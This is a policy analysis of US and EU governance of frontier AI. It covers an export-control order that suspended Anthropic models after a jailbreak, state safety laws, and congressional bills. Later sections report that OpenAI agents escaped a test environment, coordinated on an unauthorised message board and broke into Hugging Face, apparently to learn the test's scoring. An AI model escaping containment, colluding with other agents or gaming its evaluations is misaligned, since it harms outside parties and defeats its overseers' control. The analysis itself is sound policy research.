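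The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The United States had also never before enforced export controls on an AI model.

The trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found one in Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

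*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the jailbreak, which he said could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

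Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general rule.

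More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But Spencer Fane reports that the Amazon researchers also got Fable to write code that exploits a flaw. That is more serious than listing bugs, although Anthropic's tests apparently showed that weaker models could also write such code.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had conducted no review, and said none was required. The government does not seem to have published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot check it against Anthropic's account.

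Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests the government might have applied: whether a model lets an adversary do anything new, or simply whether it has a dangerous ability. If GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, suspending Fable took little away from an adversary, so the first test favors Anthropic. Under the second, GPT-5.5 should have faced the same order, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

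The government's best answer would be that the jailbreak might have exposed abilities in Fable that GPT-5.5 lacked, even if the first demonstration was unimpressive. Officials may also have been responding to a single-source report, mentioned by Hoefer, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

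Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for excluding every foreigner, and Commerce did not explain what the military-intelligence use was. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but a licence requirement still applies only to exports.

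Sending an item abroad is an export, but the regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's country. For example, if an engineer in California shows a Brazilian colleague controlled chip designs, she has exported them to Brazil.

A customer who uses Fable doesn't receive anything like those designs. The customer sends a prompt and gets back an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers the company controls. The Harvard essay argues that this is not a release. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that the mere possibility of access is not a release because it reveals no technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

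Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, though the work is slow and difficult. The regulations still leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a deemed export.

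Rozenshtein viewed the government's authority more favorably, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". But comparing three things Commerce might try to control shows that the two assessments differ less than that suggests.

| What Commerce might control | Rozenshtein | Harvard Law Review |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The clearest fit, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control would only affect foreign staff | Giving foreign staff access is probably a release |
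| Dangerous answers | Arguably controlled technology, if someone needs the information to develop or use a controlled item such as a cyber weapon | Commerce named the models and not their answers, and did not identify the controlled items |
| Any use of the model | Far from clearly an export, so a total ban needs proof that the safeguards are inadequate | A considerable stretch, because it resembles cloud computing |

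Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and had to guess at its legal basis. His theory about dangerous answers is the best one available to the government, but it doesn't match the letter Commerce sent. A narrower letter, limited to answers that help with specific cyberattacks, would be easier to defend legally. He also notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Legislators evidently doubted that existing law covered such use.

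The Harvard essay finds the International Emergency Economic Powers Act an even weaker alternative, mainly because the act exempts informational materials.

Anthropic said it disagreed with the order, but complied and negotiated. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release and that Fable's answers are informational materials. The government lifted the order about a week later, so it has a good argument that the court has nothing left to decide. No court seems to have ruled on Legion's arguments since.

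### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after about two and a half weeks. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models. Spencer Fane adds several more specific commitments:

- a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged "extraordinarily strong"
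- government access to frontier models before release
- rapid sharing of information about jailbreaks
- computing power set aside for joint research
- work towards a security standard for the whole industry

Executive Order 14409 had made access before release voluntary, but Anthropic now had to provide it under an agreement that Commerce could enforce by restoring the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to restore them if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, but he didn't say what change in circumstances would be enough.

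### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it openly as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had changed the plan "at the request of the US government". The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together amount to an unofficial licensing system. It objects that officials decide in secret which models may be sold and who gets them first, and that they could use this power to favour friends. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified.

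OpenAI received no order, and a request that delays a launch by less than two weeks may simply have seemed reasonable to the company. But Kessler's testimony supported the critics' case. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer didn't volunteer, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

After that answer, a developer has good reason to treat a government request as a condition of release. In one respect, it is worse off than a licence applicant. A licensing statute normally sets standards and lets the applicant appeal, but these companies had neither standards nor a way to appeal. The testing framework that might have supplied some standards was still secret after the 1 August deadline. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished it in early August and chose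 not to publish it.

### The response abroad

Critics of the June order said it would push foreign customers towards Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that this began immediately, and call three announcements responses to the order. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model the day after the order. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its own new model as free of "the risk of export controls".

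Building a model takes longer than a day, so Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, and the same is almost certainly true of Rio's model. At most, the order affected when the companies released their models and how they promoted them. Sakana's slogan clearly refers to export controls, so the order gave competitors something to advertise, but this doesn't show that customers switched.

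Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The order lasted less than three weeks, so most of that rise must have come before it and had another cause. Graylin and Rosenwasser stress the Chinese models' low prices. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they may not represent governments or large companies. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing usage just before and just after it, while accounting for the existing trend.

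On 3 August, five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could challenge a restriction. The five senators Spencer Fane names are all Democrats, although it calls their letter bipartisan. They warned that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" would strengthen the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. This is sensible, since a customer who has lost a service overnight has a reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off, but none of these sources measures how many customers acted on that incentive.

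### Power over release, access and training

The June order is strong evidence that the US government can stop the release of a privately funded model. The Commerce Department got two leading models taken offline within hours, although Anthropic, their developer, objected publicly and the legal theory was doubtful. The threat of criminal penalties and the lack of time to go to court mattered more than the strength of the legal argument. The models being closed and running on servers Anthropic controlled also helped, since an order could not have recalled published weights.

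Exclusion from military contracts had less effect. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but it kept its two restrictions.

None of these measures directly limited training. Anthropic could still train new models, and its American staff could use Fable and Mythos internally, but the order did affect foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical employees at leading American developers are foreign-born, and that such a ban locks most of their engineers out. This overstates the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the regulations don't count as foreign.

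The legal case for controlling access is strongest for employees who handle weights or source code. The Commerce Department could probably disrupt a training run by requiring licences for the foreign engineers working on it. Rozenshtein warns that such a requirement could exclude researchers who might fix a security problem, and over time would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. It would also be a haphazard way to limit training, since its effect would depend on the nationality of a company's staff rather than the danger of the model.

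In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, were taking an internal cybersecurity test and were apparently looking for the answers. Controls on release would not have stopped the prototype, because it did the damage before any customer could use it. To prevent that kind of accident, a government would need authority over training or internal use, which the US government did not try to exercise in these cases.

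## What do current laws require of frontier AI developers?

The laws that American states have written for frontier developers require them to publish a safety policy, follow it, describe each new model on release and report serious accidents. The EU's AI Act also requires them to reduce the largest risks, and EU officials can take a model off the European market. None of these laws lets a government stop a training run or cap its size. Congress has passed no comparable law, though several bills would go much further than the states have.

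### Five laws compared

California, New York and Illinois have laws with largely the same wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the final text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December. Pozza, Scott and White report that the governor had negotiated changes to it, which lawmakers passed in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended version. Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

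California added a different kind of law when Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements for independent organisations that assess AI models. It resembles the private certification that Ball proposed.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. It sets heavier duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk to the European public or economy.

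| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeded $500 million the year before | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Organisations that verify AI models; developers may choose to use them | Providers of models on the EU market; the act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
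| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Similar framework and reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | None for developers that stay out | Document the model; respect copyright; for systemic risk, also test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
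| Stage it reaches | Mainly release; reporting on internal use | Release and internal use; filing needed to develop a model in the state | As in New York | Whatever a developer submits for assessment | Mainly models on the market; notice can come due during training |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Government Operations Agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
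| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | None for not taking part | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for filing; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
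| Can it stop or cap a training run? | No | No | No | No | No |

All three states count the computing used in later rounds of training as well as in the original run, which partly addresses Ball's objection to compute thresholds. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have so far been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

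The revenue test leaves a gap for privately funded research. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model while earning too little revenue to count as a large developer. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model and report critical incidents, but it would not need to publish a safety framework. The main fines in all three states apply only to large developers.

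### What the safety frameworks must contain

The state laws concentrate on *catastrophic risk*. They define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These laws therefore don't cover job losses, bias or ordinary fraud by a human user.

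A large developer's framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what level of ability triggers extra safeguards, how it protects unreleased weights and who in the company is responsible. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for not following its own framework.

That makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but developers can change them. Under all three laws, a developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The first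 criticism is fair about the state laws but less so about the EU's AI Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their own policies say, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough.

Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

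### How far the laws reach before release

A developer must publish its report on a new model before or when it releases the model. None of the states requires a waiting period or official approval, so a company can publish its test results and release the model on the same day.

The rules on internal use are more unusual. A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before any customer has used it, but these laws don't let them order the company to stop using it.

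New York and Illinois come closest to regulating training. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither law gives officials grounds to reject a complete statement, so this is a registration requirement rather than a licence.

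Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for developing a model without registering as $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs, after a hearing. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to stop any business from persistently breaking the law. The court might issue such an order against a developer that refused to register, though the developer could end the matter by submitting the form.

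New York and California considered stronger rules. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act repealed that version and dropped the ban. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down.

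Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, a power that goes further than any state regulator's. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and it may know this before training ends. The Commission could therefore learn of a training run while it is under way, though the act's research exemption would generally let the company continue.

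### Which accidents a developer must report

The states use the same four categories of *critical safety incident*:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

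These laws would not require a company to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone was hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service had taken them.

California's law was already in force in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, but its definition of a reportable incident doesn't clearly cover the accident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its models had deceived it and whether their behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill. A careful company would probably report such an incident, though it could reasonably argue that the law didn't require it to.

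### What the fines mean to a large developer

A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, about the rate Reuters reported for Anthropic in summer 2026, would earn California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in about eight minutes. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026), as is Illinois's, and the developer would earn that in 24 minutes. A full year without a disclosure statement in New York would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, or about three minutes of revenue.

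The EU's maximum fine, 3% of the same figure, would be $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue. California would need to prove 1,950 violations to reach that sum. The laws don't specify how to count violations, so one failure that affects several models or lasts several months might lead to more than one fine, but thousands seem very unlikely.

The European figure is too high because the $65 billion is a run rate, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The AI Act uses turnover in the previous financial year, which for a company growing this fast could be a small fraction of the run rate. A fine imposed a year later would reflect the higher revenue. For a slower-growing company such as Google, run rate and previous-year turnover would be much closer.

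State fines take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies they cover. A developer with revenue of $501 million would lose about 0.2% of a year's sales for a first violation. For the leading developers, bad publicity and the loss of business customers are probably stronger reasons to comply than the fine. Employees also give developers a reason to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Californian staff who work on AI risks can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, although only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties.

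### The December 2025 order and the White House accord

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. It also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

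An executive order cannot override state law by itself. *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a valid agency rule issued under one. The order could discourage states by making their laws expensive to defend, but New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois and California both passed new AI safety laws in 2026.

The three states use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions for frontier developers. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have met most of what all three require. All three also let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists and the state approves it. Illinois will approve only federal rules that include equivalent audits. Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance needlessly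 difficult, which is a reasonable complaint about AI law in general but a weaker one about the laws for frontier developers.

California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer. An agency such as the Pentagon could therefore override part of the law for one company through the terms of a contract, without any action by Congress.

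In September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation. The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore the auditors. It may have some indirect legal force in California, which bars frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to be keeping its audit promises could break that rule.

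### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, part of a wider draft package called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It starts from the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws and would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the Commerce Department. The very largest would also have to hire federally licensed auditors.

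The federal proposal differs from the state laws in its emergency power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give an American official explicit authority to halt training. The secretary would still need evidence that the danger was imminent. During training, most of that evidence would come from the developer's own tests, so the power's usefulness would depend largely on the reporting and auditing rules.

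By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under the new version, states could still set stricter rules, which suits states such as Illinois but gives developers less of the uniformity they want. ARI would accept preemption only if the federal law is strong, and then only for narrow subjects such as testing for catastrophic risk.

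Other proposals would give the government different powers:

| Proposal | What the government could do | When it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Block a release or reverse it | After required tests show unacceptable risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict development, internal use or deployment | When catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to shut down its AI systems | When they cause certain catastrophic incidents |
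| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Until a new federal safety agency exists, in the case of the pause |

The plan in the table's first row comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June 2026. He compares frontier models to aircraft and would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A federal agency or private bodies it supervises could do the testing. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models had no such protection.

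Amodei runs a company that can afford this testing more easily than a new competitor could, so he has a commercial interest in supporting it. But his plan would also let officials block the release of his company's most valuable product. The plan mainly covers the release of models, so it would not by itself have prevented an accident like OpenAI's. He accepts that stricter rules may become necessary if models come to threaten all of humanity.

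Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown once those systems had caused certain kinds of catastrophe, which would be late to respond to a fast-moving attack.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence ban in September 2026. Crowell & Moring list some of the ban's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running despite attempts at shutdown. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, so today's models arguably meet the first criterion. Whether the ban would cover existing products therefore depends on how many criteria a model must meet, and how well.

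### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put them at 259 or more of the 435 House seats and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate from January. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator. Bills that Congress has not passed by January will expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new Democratic majority is large enough to pass a bill in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. AP reports that Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, and that lawmakers have not agreed on preemption or on which core ideas belong in a final bill.

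Requirements for audits and incident reports seem most likely to pass. Both parties have sponsored them, and the companies have already accepted outside auditors in the White House accord. A ban on superintelligence looks very unlikely while Trump is president. It is harder to predict whether the FRONTIER Act's emergency power will pass, because it began with bipartisan support but would give a cabinet secretary authority over research inside private companies. A serious accident could change these odds quickly.

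### Restrictions on data centres

Voters have been more willing than Congress to restrict AI. According to Crowell & Moring, they passed more than 40 ballot measures in November to limit data centres, and 56% of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some local governments have also temporarily halted new data-centre construction.

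These rules limit computing capacity rather than models. A county that refuses a data centre doesn't know whether it would have trained a frontier model, run a finished one or stored a bank's records. The developer can build elsewhere or rent existing machines. It can also move computing power from serving customers to training, which would keep its next model on schedule but slow its service to customers.

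If enough places refused, however, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and the largest training runs might be delayed or smaller. That would constrain training, which none of the five laws does, but it would not specifically target dangerous models. Forty local measures are probably too few to have this effect nationally, especially if other places still want the investment.

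Many supporters of these measures have other concerns. Amodei sees hostility to data centres mostly as an outlet for wider economic worries about AI, and the federal data centre bills deal with electricity prices, water and emissions. One of these bills advanced in the Senate by 73 votes to 25 on 9 November. It combines changes to federal permits with protection for electricity customers, and could make some data centres easier to build. Local restrictions are fairly safe from the administration's campaign against state AI laws, because the December 2025 order told officials not to propose preempting rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

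## Why might a law fail to change what private developers do?

A law on frontier AI can survive every court challenge and still have little effect on what companies build. Officials may know too little to enforce it, the damage may come before it takes effect, or companies may move the work to where the law doesn't apply. The industry can also use its money to keep the law weak.

### What the regulator doesn't know

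A developer works with a model for months before any outsider sees it. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests went badly and what its own staff use the model for, and competition gives it a reason to keep most of this secret. IFP, a think tank in Washington, writes that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and tend to be general and sanitised because the government has too few experts to ask for more.

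Most of those experts work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tested Anthropic's repaired filter in June. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. IFP's figure for fiscal 2026 is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan. The British institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) and the annual report of DSIT, the British science ministry, describe how much testing the two bodies have done.

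| | US CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Testing so far | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | More than 30 models |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

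The testing figures for the British institute and CAISI look similar, but they are a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, because an evaluation may cover only one ability of one model. Transformer's comparison of the companies' published safety documents is more informative. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The companies choose what to include, and some American findings may be classified, but the gap is at least consistent with the difference in funding.

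Money is part of the explanation. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for a CAISI specialist, and the White House science adviser told Congress that such people could easily earn more in industry, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. IFP thinks the center needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would authorise $20 million. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors that bill, thinks the center needs close to $100 million, roughly what the four largest technology companies together spend on capital projects in an hour.

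More funding wouldn't solve CAISI's political problem. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and the center has had no permanent leader since his successor resigned. In June, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its test results, which prompted a letter from a Republican senator (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center now reports informally to the White House. Transformer found that the center's tests had little influence on the decision to suspend Fable, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation.

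Even a well-funded tester would lack good ways to test for some of the most serious dangers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The evidence on AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, is also thin. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests check only whether an agent reached the right result, such as a booked flight, so they miss serious mistakes along the way.

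### When testing runs out of time

These shortages matter most under laws that give officials a deadline. Under the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which Khan examines, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to go ahead. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

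Under this plan, the test would constrain developers least when the testers were busiest. Several developers releasing models in the same month could overwhelm a small office, even if no company delayed deliberately. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems a fair compromise, because a deadline with no consequence for the government would let an underfunded office hold up a harmless product indefinitely.

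A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and would fine those that don't $100,000 a day or more, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). With the weights, officials could run their own tests without relying on the company's cooperation, though 21 days is a short time to test a model that its developer has studied for months.

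Anthropic's draft bill would bring in outside evaluators and require them to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could then halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. This would protect companies from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would also require the government to prove its case with less information than the company has.

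Senators have discussed reversing that burden. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Officials would still need to be skilled enough to recognise a bad answer, but they wouldn't have to discover the problem themselves.

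Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to test their models directly rather than build an industry of private auditors whom the developers would pay. By that reasoning, the United States is short of testers mostly by choice. The British institute has hired over a hundred specialists for less than the price Obernolte suggests.

### Harm before release

Most rules for frontier models apply when a company releases one. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an internal test.

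OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

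The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even a well-written law requiring developers to report accidents could not have produced a warning from OpenAI during that week.

The proposals in Congress differ on whether a company must report this kind of accident at all. OpenAI's framework, published less than six weeks before the attack, covers incidents involving "deployed models", which would leave out the unreleased prototype that took part. The FRONTIER Act is broader, and its critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model (Office of Representative Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts four triggers in the bill,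 three of which require no injury or damage. One is loss of control of a model. The post's author, who isn't a lawyer, thinks any escape from a test environment would qualify, which is the natural reading. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework also names agents that escape from secure testing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

European law is more open to dispute. On one reading, the AI Act's research exemption also covers accidents in laboratory tests, so a provider need not report them. That reading fits the prototype but is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which launched broadly on 8 July, three days before the attack. Once a model is on the market, the exemption for earlier testing no longer clearly applies, even if the accident happens in-house.

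A break-in at a software company may also fall outside the act's definition of a serious incident, which covers results such as death, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. There is therefore a reasonable case for a duty to report Sol's part in the attack, but only a weak one for a duty to report the prototype's. A regulator would have trouble separating the two, since they took part in the same attack.

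Reporting an accident helps officials learn from it but does not prevent it. Preventing accidents would require rules about the test itself, such as how a company isolates its agents, who watches them and when it must shut them down. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The examination would have to come early to help, because a company often discovers a dangerous ability by running the test that could go wrong.

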